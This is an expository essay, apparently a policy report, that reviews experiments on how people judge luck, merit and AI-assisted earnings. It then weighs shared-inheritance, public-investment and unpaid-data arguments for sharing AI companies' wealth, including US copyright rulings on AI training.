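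Suppose the winner solves 20 problems and gets $3.00, while the loser solves 19 and gets nothing. One argument is that the winner should keep the $3.00 because the winner's own answers generated it. The other is that the loser would have earned $2.85 without the winner. Since both workers could have produced that much, they should share it equally, and the winner should get only the last 15 cents outright. On this view the loser deserves about $1.43, and a loser who had solved only five problems would deserve much less.

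Spectators mostly followed the first argument. When workers had chosen the contest, 58% of spectators gave the loser nothing, compared with 10% when a random draw had picked the winner. The loser's score didn't affect how much spectators transferred. The pattern was the same when workers had no choice about entering the contest, or didn't know there was one.

These spectators were 308 students at a Norwegian business school, who were probably unusually willing to let winners keep the money. NHH reports milder results among ordinary Americans. About a third of them redistributed nothing, and the winner kept about two-thirds of the money on average. The margin of victory still mattered little. Compared with winning by luck, winning by the smallest possible margin raised acceptance far more than any further increase in the lead did.

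### Unequal starts

Luck can also work earlier, by giving one person better tools, schooling or incentives. That person then really does perform better, but because of an advantage they did not earn. *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2023) tested whether people correct for this in a series of experiments with about 9,000 Americans.

Workers earned either 50 cents or 10 cents per task, and a lottery decided the rate. In one condition they learned their rate only after working, so everyone had the same incentive while working. In the other they learned it beforehand, and those on the high rate did about three times as many tasks. If one worker does 30 tasks for $15 and another does 10 for $1, a spectator who divides the $16 in proportion to tasks done will give them $12 and $4. But the second worker would probably have done about 30 tasks at the higher rate, and a spectator who allows for that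 will give them $8 each.

Spectators rewarded effort the same way under both conditions. Andre's sample was large enough to rule out compensation of more than 0.8% of the total, about 13 cents in this example. Spectators knew that the rates affected effort and slightly overestimated the effect. Reminding them of this effect just before they decided did not change their decisions.

Spectators did compensate the disadvantaged worker, on average, when Andre told them exactly what that worker would have done at the high rate. Even then, they disagreed about what was fair. Andre estimates that 28% want to reward people for what they would have done in equal circumstances, 40% want to reward what people actually did regardless of their circumstances, 16% never redistribute, and 15% always want equal pay.

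The same thing happened with stories about real life. In one, a Black employee doesn't try for a promotion because the boss would never grant it, and a colleague who works hard gets it. Although 81% of respondents thought the circumstances were unfair, 96% thought the unequal outcome was fair.

In *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, spectators faced a further difficulty, because they saw who had won a contest without seeing how well either worker had performed. The researchers describe the best decision with this formula, where *r* is the share of the prize to give the loser, *f* is the share that the spectator thinks the weaker performer deserves, and π is the probability that the winner really was the better performer:

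r = π·f + (1 − π)·(1 − f)

If a spectator thinks the weaker performer deserves 20% of the money, the loser's fair share, *r*, is 20% when the winner was certainly better and 50% when a coin flip decided the winner. When the probability that the winner was better, π, is 75%, *r* is 35%. The more likely it is that the wrong person won, the more a fair-minded spectator should give the loser.

The 1,170 spectators gave the loser an average of 27.6% of the prize when there was a known chance that a coin had picked the winner. They gave 23.3% when one worker instead had an advantage because the researchers had multiplied that worker's output. Most contests are close, so even a small multiplier changes many results, but spectators treated a small advantage as if it had a small effect. The gap between the two amounts shrank once spectators learned how likely it was that the better performer had won.

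### Gains from someone else's work

Heirs, spouses and some shareholders get rich through other people's efforts. If only a person's own effort justifies income, two people who did nothing should get the same. But equalising their money undoes what others achieved on their behalf.

Freyer and Guenther (2025), in *Passive inequality and the dilemma of meritocracy*, recruited pairs of real-life friends. In some cases workers earned money for themselves, and in others they earned it for their friends. The initial division of $10 depended on either a random draw or the number of tasks each worker had completed. A representative sample of 543 Americans then decided whether to redistribute the money.

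When inequality came from a random draw, spectators removed about 80% of it. They removed only about 5% when it came from the recipients' own work and about 8% when it came from work by the recipients' friends, so it made little difference whether the recipients had done the work themselves. Many spectators who recognised the dilemma reasoned that neither friend had earned anything, and so gave priority to the workers. Spectators who believed that workers strongly favoured their own friends redistributed less.

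Freyer and Guenther point out that the design differs from inheritance because the sums were small and the workers didn't decide who would receive the money. The paper also cites two earlier studies in which the worker and the recipient were strangers. In both, people treated the recipients' gains much more like luck, though one study asked the recipients themselves, who had an interest in the answer. The relationship between worker and recipient may matter more than the fact that somebody worked for the money.

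### What excuses a lucky gain

Action and ownership explain much of this, but "doing something" is too broad a definition of action. The workers in Yusof and Sartor's coin-flip treatment did the same work as those who sold to a buyer, yet spectators still took away most of the lucky worker's advantage. Work seems to excuse luck only when the money came from the work. Talent, a narrow victory and a useful skill all meet that condition, though spectators' acceptance of market luck was only about halfway between their acceptance of a coin flip and of better performance.

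Ownership is a claim that comes with the action and can pass to someone else. This account fits the experiment with friends better than the studies with strangers, perhaps because a transfer nobody would have chosen doesn't look like a gift.

Findings on chosen risk are mixed. Andre cites evidence that even a choice between identical options makes people more willing to accept the result, so choice seems to matter even when it doesn't affect the outcome. Yet in *Just Luck*, most people wanted to redistribute after real gambles with real alternatives. A plausible reading is that people hold gamblers responsible for taking the gamble but still attribute the money to luck.

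People seldom correct for unequal starts unless they are certain of the effect, and even then they do not always do so. Certainty made correction more common in both Andre's experiment and the contest with multipliers. But in a second experiment, Drucker randomly gave some workers harder tasks and showed everyone how much harder they were. About a quarter of spectators compensated for this, while 55% paid for output alone. Among people dividing their own money, those with harder tasks took something extra, but those with easier tasks gave nothing back.

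In other studies, spectators corrected more for luck without such certainty. Freyer and Guenther cite work by Dong and colleagues, and by Bhattacharya and Mollerstrom, in which luck determined workers' training or whether they could work at all. Spectators in those studies redistributed an amount about halfway between the amounts for outcomes due to pure luck and pure effort. An advantage such as access to work may be easier to see as unfair than an incentive that makes people try harder.

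Uncertainty can also work against the winner. *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* (Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues, 2021) found that when meritocrats couldn't tell whether a gap came from performance or luck, most moved towards an equal split. An equal split limits the size of any mistake, because giving everything to the wrong person is worse than giving half to each. The response may depend on what people are unsure about. They split the money when they don't know whether the winner performed better, but mostly reward the better performance when they can see it and are unsure only of its cause.

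### A founder, an investor and an employee

Three hypothetical shareholders own stakes in the same AI company on the day it lists its shares. The founder's stake is worth $20 billion. An early investor paid $20 million for a stake now worth $5 billion. An employee who joined a year ago received shares that were worth $1 million and are now worth $6 million. This section infers how people would judge their wealth from experiments that involved only a few dollars and did not ask spectators to judge anyone like these three.

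The founder's wealth is the best protected, because talent, years of work and a product that customers want all tie it to something the founder did. Suppose a rival company with equally able staff finished a few weeks later and is worth a tenth as much. The contest experiments suggest that most Americans would give the narrow lead a great deal of weight, and the experiments on unequal starts suggest that few would deduct much for a privileged education. To argue that others could have done the same, critics would probably need to show that a particular rival with the same computing power would have built the same thing. Even so, spectators usually moved some money away from a better performer, so people could accept a founder's strong claim and still support a partial levy.

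The investor did none of the work, but took a risk and supplied money that the company used. The founder also agreed to the deal, so the gain somewhat resembles the earnings that workers passed to their friends, though the founder and investor were closer to strangers. *Just Luck* suggests that many people would want the lucky investor to share with investors who backed similar companies and lost everything. The public's claim depends on whether people see those who never invested as similar to the cautious players who took the safe payment. If so, the investor owes them little. But most people cannot buy shares in a company before it lists them, so they never turned down the gamble, which gives critics of the investor's gain a good argument.

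The employee's original $1 million looks like pay for a skill in demand. The market-luck experiments suggest people would largely accept such pay, though less readily than pay for extra effort. The $5 million rise is harder to defend, because one recent recruit probably had little effect on the share price. An engineer with the same skills who joined the rival company that week worked just as hard and gained almost nothing. In the experiments, when two people did equal work and luck decided the money, spectators split it almost equally. They might be more lenient toward the employee because $6 million is small beside $20 billion, but none of these experiments varied the prize over so wide a range.

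A stock levy would cut all three holdings by the same proportion, so voters who wanted to treat the founder and the employee differently would need another kind of tax.

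## Whether AI fortunes and AI-assisted earnings look earned

The founder, the investor and the employee would have much the same claims to their shares if their company made lorries. AI adds a complication because people may feel that a machine did the work. When a designer makes an advert with an image generator, for example, a client may wonder whether the designer deserves the full fee. That doubt doesn't carry over to the owner of the company that built the generator, because the designer's saved effort has no bearing on how hard the company's engineers worked or whether its investors took a real risk.

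Arguments about AI wealth often fail to separate the fortunes of AI owners from the earnings of workers who use AI, as if the owners' profits must be unearned because the output took little human effort. Researchers have tested whether workers' AI-assisted earnings look earned several times since 2025. For owners, the best evidence comes from an experiment on famous billionaires who got rich before the current AI boom, so applying it to AI fortunes is an extrapolation.

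### Paying AI users less

In *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues asked 303 people to imagine running a small business that usually paid designers $40 to $60 for about an hour's work. A new designer agreed to make an advert and estimated that it would take about an hour. Half the participants also read that they had agreed to the designer's request to use an AI system. These participants offered $33 on average, while the others offered $47. Both groups had the same time estimate, so the lower offer wasn't a discount for saved time.

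The researchers ran 11 studies with 3,846 participants in total and found the same pattern throughout. These are some of the average results:

| What participants decided | Worker without AI | Worker with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for a new freelance designer | $47 | $33 |
| Fee for a designer they had worked with for four years | $53 | $40 |
| Bonus for a salaried designer | $31 | $16 |
| Share of participants who would raise staff pay after productivity grew | 79% | 52% |
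| Real bonus for one online worker, out of a possible $5 | $3.27 | $2.28 |
| Real $1 divided among four online workers, total for each pair | 65 cents | 35 cents |

For the real bonuses, the researchers paid 60 online workers to write posts promoting a fictional coffee maker and chose four posts of similar length and quality. In the study with the $1 pool, they labelled two of the four writers as AI users at random, whether or not those writers had used it. The 140 "managers" gave the labelled pair about half as much as the other pair, a gap of 0.30 on the 0-to-1 measure of inequality. The quality of the posts can't explain this gap, because the posts were about equally good and the labels were random.

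Kim and colleagues think people pay AI users less because they give them less credit. One of their studies asked participants how much credit the designer deserved. In a statistical model, the lower credit given to AI users accounted for $6.33 of the $11 difference in pay. Participants answered the credit questions after setting the fee, though, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

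Participants offered less when a designer used AI, but not when a designer sought human help. The average offer was $35.30 for a designer using AI, $48.60 for one working alone, and $53.60 for one who asked to work with another human designer. The last offer may have been highest because participants thought the second designer also needed paying.

A contract gave workers some protection, though the evidence for this is fairly weak. In one version, the company had always paid a $100 bonus for this sort of extra task, and the cut that the researchers traced to lower credit was about $27. In another, the designer's contract promised the bonus, and that cut was about $17. The plausible range for the difference runs from almost nothing to $20. If the difference is real, people are more reluctant to reduce an income they consider undeserved when its recipient already has a formal right to it.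 Shareholders have such a right, so the same reluctance might protect them too.

### Paying to destroy an AI user's bonus

People lose nothing by offering less, but *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether they would give up their own money to punish someone for using AI. Workers in the study counted emojis in five picture grids and earned 20 pence for each correct answer. Some could press a button to see an always-correct answer from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

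A representative sample of 491 people in the UK then saw how the workers had done the job. Each participant had 40 pence and could spend any amount of it to reduce a worker's £1 bonus. Each penny spent cut the bonus by five pence, which nobody received. Participants saw only workers with perfect scores, so the workers differed only in how they had reached their answers.

On average, participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of a worker who had no access to the model. They destroyed 14% when the worker had used it for one grid, 25% for three grids and 36% for all five. Some people destroy money in these games without an obvious reason, which explains the 10%, so AI use accounts for about 26 percentage points of the 36. Participants varied a lot. Half destroyed no more than 20% of the heaviest user's bonus, and a smaller group destroyed much more.

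Workers who said they had not used the model lost slightly more than workers whom participants could see had not used it (11.5% against 9.7%), presumably because some participants didn't believe the workers' claims. Participants who regularly used language models themselves increased the punishment less steeply as a worker's use rose. This hostility will fade if people become more lenient as they use AI more, but the experiment can't show whether they do, because it compared different people at one time.

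Counting emojis is an extreme case. A worker who presses the button for every grid contributes almost nothing, which breaks the link between work and money that makes people tolerate other kinds of luck. Each participant also judged 13 cases in a row, which drew attention to AI use, but the results were similar in an analysis of only the first group of cases each person saw.

People may also pay AI users less because they doubt the users' ability. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers scored 20 real profiles showing how accurate other workers had been in a first job and how much they had used AI. The scorers earned more if they correctly predicted performance in a second job, so they had no financial reason to mark anyone down for unfairness. They still gave lower scores to people who had relied more on AI, despite having been through the same kind of evaluation themselves. Participants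 in the emoji experiment also rated heavier users as lazier and less competent.

The type of work probably matters as well. *Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work* (Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment to test this, but the experiment is unfinished. UK workers either count zeros in a grid of numbers or write a short space adventure for children aged five to eight, with or without a chatbot. Spectators then divide €6 between two workers, as in the experiment by Almås and colleagues, but in the chatbot versions they also learn who relied on AI more. The researchers expect spectators to accept AI in the routine task, where it looks like a useful tool, and to redistribute more in the creative task, where it may look like cheating. The researchers also vary whether a human or an AI judges the stories.

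### When AI widens the gap

In the pay studies, the client kept whatever the designer lost, and in the emoji experiment the money disappeared. Neither outcome shares AI's gains. If employers behaved like the participants in these studies, they would pay AI users less and keep the difference, which would move income from workers to owners. In the study about productivity growth, participants read that they had provided the AI tools, so some may have thought the gain was rightfully theirs.

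Vesely and Amaris (2025), in *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, asked 750 people to choose between income distributions in hypothetical scenarios. AI was the reason certain people started out with more in some scenarios but not in others. Participants preferred somewhat more equal distributions when AI was the cause. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. They describe the shift as "not dramatic" and conclude that it doesn't by itself call for a fundamental change in redistributive policy.

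Experience with AI can also affect people's politics without making them resent anyone's income. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment in which 1,041 working-age people in the UK did three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. About half were encouraged to use ChatGPT and the rest were told not to. The ChatGPT group became more positive about AI and no more afraid of losing their jobs. They also supported more progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left. The researchers think participants expected to benefit personally but worried about others who would lose out through no fault of their own. Such people might back generous support for displaced workers without objecting to AI fortunes.

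Simply telling people about automation has had weaker effects. Haslberger and colleagues describe experiments by Zhang in which information about the risks changed people's beliefs but not the policies they wanted. They also describe an experiment by Gallego and colleagues in which people became keener to slow technology down but no keener to compensate those it harmed. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings about automation and jobs. The findings reduced their worries, but raised demand for policies among some and lowered it among others, depending on their prior beliefs.

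*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* reports that people in Western Europe whose occupations are more exposed to AI tend to support redistribution less, which fits the idea that many of them expect higher wages. This is a correlation, and people in exposed occupations may differ in other ways. Still, it is a reason to doubt that support for sharing AI wealth will grow automatically as AI spreads through workplaces.

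### Four messages about billionaires

In *Billionaire Superstar*, Perez-Truglia and Yusof (2024) studied attitudes toward wealthy owners. They surveyed 9,013 Americans in January and March 2024 and assigned each to one of five billionaires: Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg or Michael Bloomberg. Some participants then received a message about their assigned billionaire, while a comparison group received none.

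There were four kinds of message. One showed a luxurious home, such as Gates's $130 million mansion. Another compared the billionaire's income with a typical American's, usually by the hour. A third reported that the 25 richest Americans paid an average tax rate of 16%, while a typical American paid 21%. The fourth suggested that the billionaire's wealth did not come only from honest hard work. For Bezos, it quoted an interview in which he said luck had played a major part in Amazon's success. For Gates, it cited a newspaper article alleging that he had stolen the idea for Microsoft. The researchers found no suitable article about Bloomberg, so they left him out of this part.

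Afterwards, participants chose a tax rate for yearly income above $10 million. Those who saw no message chose 42.5% on average, compared with an actual top rate of 37%. The table shows how each message changed that choice and two other measures. The last two columns are in standard deviations, and "n.s." marks estimates not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Message | Preferred top tax rate (percentage points) | Belief that billionaires' taxes are unfairly low | Support for taxing the rich, across six measures |
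|---|---|---|---|
| Luxurious home | +2.0 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Income | +1.9 | +0.04 (n.s.) | +0.02 (n.s.) |
| Luck or dishonesty | −0.1 (n.s.) | +0.06 (n.s.) | +0.02 (n.s.) |
| Low tax rate | −3.9 | +0.22 | −0.11 |

The luck message did not make participants want to tax the billionaire more, even though they believed it. Their agreement that he had earned his wealth through honest hard work fell by 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 6. They also respected him less and thought he deserved his wealth less. The researchers had asked 81 academics, mostly professors, to predict the results, and on average they expected every message to raise the preferred tax rate by 5 to 10 points.

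The estimate for the luck message is uncertain by about two points in either direction, so the data rule out the large increases the experts expected but not an increase of about one point. It also isn't a pure test of luck, because it includes an allegation of theft. But an accusation of dishonesty should damage someone more than good fortune does, so including one makes the lack of a clear effect more surprising.

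Perez-Truglia and Yusof suggest that people see real success as a mixture of skill, effort, opportunity and sometimes cheating. As long as skill and effort played some part, people find it hard to justify a higher tax because luck also helped. This fits the experiments on market luck and unequal starts. People also seem willing to tax a fortune without thinking it undeserved. Participants who saw no message rated how much the billionaires deserved their wealth at 3.3 out of 6 on average, slightly above the midpoint, yet 78.5% supported a minimum income tax for the richest households.

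The message about low tax rates had the strongest effects. People who read it felt more strongly that billionaires paid too little, but they chose a lower top rate. The study's explanation is that people judge a tax increase by how far it departs from current practice. Suppose someone thinks billionaires pay 30% and should pay 40%. If that person learns that billionaires pay only 20%, and is comfortable asking for only ten points more, they will now choose 30%. Consistent with this, the preferred rate fell more among people who had overestimated what billionaires pay. If the explanation is right, any plan to take half of a company's stock faces a serious difficulty, because the public currently takes none.

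About a month later, most of the effects persisted at roughly half their original size, but the effect of the income message on preferred tax rates had disappeared. The picture of the home worked better than the figures, and participants reacted similarly whether they had guessed its price too high or too low. Showing how owners spend their money may therefore help a tax campaign more than showing how they made it. The sample leaned young, educated and Democratic, and only 18% were Republicans.

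### How much AI adds to the case for a transfer

The experiments measure different things, so there is no single figure for the effect of AI. The effect was largest for individual workers, who lost about 30% of a fee or bonus, and modest on how equal people wanted incomes to be. Nobody has yet measured how much AI's involvement changes the tax people want on an owner's fortune. The nearest evidence is the experiment on billionaires, in which casting doubt on how they made their money had no detectable effect on the tax rate people chose.

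Even the best result in that experiment, two extra points of tax on income above $10 million, is small beside the proposals of 2026. Somebody with an income of $1 billion a year would owe about $20 million more. The hypothetical founder with a $20 billion stake would owe nothing extra in a year without income, but would lose $10 billion to a levy of half the stock, which is about 500 times as much as the $20 million. People might judge a yearly income tax and a one-time levy differently, but a message that adds two points to a tax rate is unlikely to make them accept a levy that large.

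People who give a designer less credit because AI did part of the job may think the rest belongs to whoever built or paid for the AI, though none of these experiments tested this. A campaign that relies on the feeling that AI does the work could therefore strengthen the founder's claim, unless it also explains why the founder shouldn't get all the credit for the AI.

More direct tests are on the way. Economists often register the design of an experiment before collecting data, and three registered trials deal with AI and redistribution, though none has published results yet:

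- Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to survey 1,500 people in June 2026. Some would learn that AI may raise the returns to owning businesses, software and data centres, and that wealthier households hold most of these assets. Questions about wealth inequality and taxes on capital would follow immediately. This is the closest of the three to the owner's case.
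- Okubo and Wagner (2026), in *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, are telling half of about 9,000 people in Japan what share of the country's workers have jobs highly exposed to AI. They will ask everyone about reducing income differences and taxing high earners, and will repeat the questions in early 2027 to see whether any effect lasts. The sample is large enough to detect a shift of about 6% of a standard deviation.
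- Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, planned to give up to 4,000 people, mainly in low- and middle-income countries, information about one aspect of AI, such as job losses or privacy. Their questions include one set on AI-related redistribution.

Even if people clearly favoured sharing AI wealth, they might still object to the government taking it. In a survey by the non-profit JUST Capital, 65% of Americans said that everyone should benefit financially from the wealth AI companies generate, but Rodemeier and Sun (2026) found that Americans vote for less redistribution than their own choices about fairness imply. Liberals worried that the government would misuse the money, while conservatives objected in principle to coercion and the violation of property rights. Showing that an owner was lucky, or that a machine did the work, does not answer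 the conservatives' objection, because people can own things they did not earn. To answer it, supporters of a transfer would have to show that part of the wealth never belonged to the owner.

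## The claim that AI is built on something everyone owns

A levy on AI wealth looks less like confiscation if the public already owned part of that wealth. Supporters of sharing it give three reasons to think the public did. The first is *shared inheritance*, the idea that companies made AI out of writing and knowledge that humanity built up over centuries. The second is *public investment*, since governments paid for some of the research and infrastructure behind AI. The third is *unpaid data*, because living people wrote, drew and coded the material that trained the models, and most of them received nothing. Some supporters also call for compensating people who lose their jobs to AI, but that argument doesn't depend on ownership, since a paralegal replaced by a chatbot may deserve help even if the company that made it rightfully owns all of it.

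Politicians often merge these claims. Sanders wrote that AI is built on "our collective intelligence", and also that companies took creative work "without permission, without acknowledgment, without compensation". But no single novelist could have granted permission to use knowledge that belongs to everybody, and a cheque to every American doesn't repay novelists if the knowledge is theirs. His bill is based on shared inheritance, which also seems to be the most popular justification. In one survey, 46% chose shared knowledge, 32% job loss and 13% data.

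### Shared inheritance

The argument has four steps:

1. AI models get much of their value from humanity's accumulated knowledge.
2. That knowledge belongs to everyone in common.
3. Whoever profits from common property owes the other owners a share.
4. A national government may collect the share and pay it to its own people.

The third step comes from old arguments about land. In *Of Property*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke held that God gave the world to everyone in common, and that people could come to own parts of it through labour. He reasoned that people own their bodies and their work, so whoever gathers apples or ploughs a field joins something of their own to it and makes it theirs, without asking everybody else. Locke added the condition that there must be "enough, and as good, left in common for others". For example,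 he wrote that a man who drinks from a river injures nobody, because he leaves the whole river for others.

Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer of the American Revolution, argued in *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96, that farming land does not end everyone's shared claim to it. In his view, a farmer owns only the improvement and owes the community a "ground-rent" for the land itself. The rent would pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. Rich and poor alike would receive the money, because it replaced an inheritance they had lost.

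Paine also calculated how much the fund would collect. He took England's wealth to be £1,300 million and assumed that all of it passed to new owners by death every thirty years, or about £43.3 million a year. He put the share that belonged to everyone at a tenth, which fits his estimate that cultivation had multiplied the value of land by ten. With an extra charge on estates that went to distant relatives or strangers, the fund would collect about £5.7 million a year. Because it collected at death, nobody would have to give up property in their lifetime. Paine blamed the system of land ownership, not the landowners of his day. Sanders, by contrast, accuses today's owners of theft and would collect all at once.

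Henry George, an American writer on economics, shifted the argument from soil to location in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). Suppose someone buys an empty city plot for $50,000, a railway station opens nearby, and the plot becomes worth $200,000. The owner did nothing to cause the rise. George wanted to leave buildings and wages untaxed and tax away the rent of land, which he thought would make it unnecessary to confiscate the land itself.

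Sanders called accumulated knowledge "a public resource far more valuable than oil", according to Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to take 50% stake in AI companies*. A country that sells a barrel of oil no longer has it, so the payment replaces something lost, but everyone still has Shakespeare after a company trains a model on his work. Locke compared taking land to drinking from a river that leaves as much for everyone else, and the comparison fits knowledge better than land. He objected to people claiming a share of what someone else had improved when they had as good left to work on themselves.

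A defender can reply that land isn't used up either. A shop doesn't use up the busy corner it stands on, but George would still charge the owner, because only one shop can stand there. Many companies, however, can use the same public text at once. Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away copies of web pages, supplied about two-thirds of the data for Meta's first two Llama models, according to the order in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Rivals could download the same pages. An input that is free to everyone can't explain why one company earns more than another, and competition should pass its value on to customers through lower prices. High profits must come from something that rivals lack, such as computing power, scarce staff or a head start. George's reasoning would justify a charge on those advantages,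 but they aren't humanity's heritage.

The best answer is that latecomers may have less text to copy. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from a group that designs new forms of ownership, quotes a 2021 internal Anthropic memo that came to light in a lawsuit. The memo predicted that angry creators would try to restrict access to their work, and RadicalxChange thinks this is now happening. If so, companies that copied early got text that later ones can't, and they did not leave "as good" for others. But RadicalxChange gives no figures for how much text has been closed off, and a founder could answer that it was the creators who closed it.

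The second step has a gap, because something can be open to everyone without belonging to them jointly. Locke noticed that anyone could take fish from the ocean, but when the law kept a field as the "joint property of this country, or this parish", nobody could fence off a part without the others' consent. Alaska's oil resembles the parish field, since the state held it before anyone drilled. Old books are more like the ocean, since anyone may print them for profit once copyright expires and owes the public nothing. AI companies can therefore fairly ask why they should be the first to pay.

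Paine's distinction between natural property, such as earth and water, and property that people invent creates a further difficulty. He thought equal shares were impossible in invented property, which would include books and theorems, because people contribute unequally to it. One can reply that nobody alive contributed to calculus or the alphabet, so nobody has a better claim than anyone else to the value this heritage adds, and equal shares are the natural default. This is probably the strongest form of the inheritance claim, but it rests more on luck than on ownership, and spectators in the experiments on talent and market demand readily let people keep gains from lucky advantages that they had put to work.

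**What the companies added.** The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* that AI systems "are not just there for the taking; they must be created". It also quotes an analyst's remark that the money for an AI wealth fund, unlike oil money, has to be "pried out of a working economy". But oil companies also have to find, drill and refine oil, and governments charge them for the resource after allowing for their costs. Companies' work affects how much they owe but doesn't settle whether they owe anything.

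The size of the public's share is hard to determine. Paine's tenth of a company worth $1.6 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first trading week, is $160 billion, while the Sanders bill would take $800 billion. Locke thought that land without labour yielded a tenth of what tilled land did, and perhaps only a hundredth. The share can't be settled by pointing out that a model would be worth nothing without human writing, because it would also be worth nothing without engineers or computers, and each would then be due the entire value. No calculation of this kind produces the half that the Sanders bill would take.

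Capita's *The New Commons* (2025), a think tank essay by Jay Chaudhary, sets aside the engineers' contribution by considering future models that improve themselves. It argues that if machines create wealth in ways nobody fully directs, the wealth can't justly belong to any one person or company. Locke would have disagreed, since he counted "the turfs my servant has cut" as his own. Most people also accept that an orchard's owner owns apples that grew overnight. Even if no human made the wealth, Chaudhary needs the further claim that the public supplied the data and infrastructure to conclude that everyone owns it, and that claim raises the earlier questions again.

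Sanders's bill would pay only people in America, although the knowledge AI is built on came from the whole world. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), his office's announcement, describes a fund paying out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or more than $1,000 for each person in the country. Divided among everyone on earth, the same money would be just over $40 each. Commentators elsewhere have noticed this mismatch, and Policy Circle's *AI needs a knowledge dividend for the human work it uses* makes a similar case for India.

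Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* proposed on its title page a fund "in every nation". Each country would charge its own landowners and pay its own people. That works for land, which every country has, but the most valuable AI companies are concentrated in a few countries. Other governments could tax what these companies sell within their borders. Americans who accept that AI is built on a shared inheritance would then have to accept that foreign governments may collect a share of the proceeds too.

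If the claim holds, the fitting policy is an equal dividend. Everyone inherited things like the alphabet equally, so there is no reason to pay some people more or to make payment depend on need or employment.

### Public investment

This argument treats the government as an investor that deserves a return because it paid for work that AI companies depend on and have profited from. The US Defense Department funded the network that grew into the internet, and Canadian public money supported research on neural networks, the technique behind current AI, long before it was profitable. Chaudhary calls this the "public equity" theory and compares it with publicly funded drug discovery, but he doesn't base his own case on it.

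Opponents can answer that governments chose to publish the research they funded for anyone to use and never asked for shares. Money given without conditions looks more like a gift than an investment, and asking for equity afterwards changes the terms. Governments also get a return through taxes on profits and wages. Supporters can reasonably reply that a company can become worth more than a trillion dollars while reporting operating losses, which leaves the public's return far behind that of private investors. Their reply about the missing conditions is weaker, since they can only say that governments could add conditions to future grants.

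A claim based on public funding has the advantage of a natural limit. If a government puts up $1 billion of a $10 billion project, it can ask for a tenth of the gains. The money would go to whichever government paid, so Canada might have a claim on an American company, and citizens would benefit only through the public budget. RadicalxChange thinks the case is strongest in "middle powers", countries that are building their own AI with public money to avoid depending on American or Chinese systems. Taxpayers there are investors from the start, so nobody has to renegotiate an earlier deal.

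### Unpaid data

Under the data claim, AI companies owe money to identifiable people whose material they copied without the required permission. Few dispute that the companies copied the material, but American courts have spent several years considering whether they needed permission. This makes copyright the best available test of the claim.

The main defence is *fair use*, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, and two have dominated the AI cases. One is whether the copier uses the work for a new purpose, which lawyers call a "transformative" use. The other is whether the copying harms the market for the original.

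In June 2025, two judges in the same California court ruled two days apart in cases about training AI on copyrighted books. William Alsup ruled on 23 June in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a suit brought by three authors. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that training on books and scanning the bought copies were both fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. According to the US Copyright Office's summary of the case, he also refused to count the lost chance to sell training licences as harm to the authors' market.

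He also found that Anthropic could have trained its models without these books, or without any books, by spending more on staff writers, engineers and energy. The money the books saved is roughly the most a company would willingly pay for them. That sum could be large and still be far less than half the company's value.

On 25 June, Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he wrote that training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases. He worried that AI could flood the market with competing books, which he thought would matter a great deal for a typical romance or spy novel but little for a celebrated biography. The thirteen authors lost because they gave almost no evidence of such harm. Alsup had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also produces competitors. Chhabria called the analogy inapt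 because one person with a model can produce countless books in a fraction of the time.

Chhabria's argument also weakens the defence that knowledge is never used up. After training, the spy novel still exists, but its author may have fewer buyers. If Locke's condition of leaving "enough, and as good" covers the chance to earn a living from writing as well as access to the text, the companies may have failed it. Ordinary competitors also take buyers away and owe nothing for it, so the argument depends on the competitor having been built from the author's own work.

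**ROSS.** In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, an appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against an AI developer on 29 September 2026. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database that contains short statements of the legal points in each judgment, called headnotes. A contractor for ROSS, a start-up, used thousands of headnotes to write about 25,000 practice questions with sample answers, and ROSS trained a legal search engine on the results. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that this was not fair use. ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw, compared itself with Westlaw in advertisements, and won over some of Westlaw's customers.

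The ruling supports the data claim less than it may seem to. Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and the ROSS tool only retrieved passages from existing judgments and wrote nothing new. Lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning on chatbots soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Writers disagree about the decision, which Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) described as a disservice to fair use. The winner was also a large company whose employees had written the headnotes, so a right to payment for data does not always get money to the people who made it.

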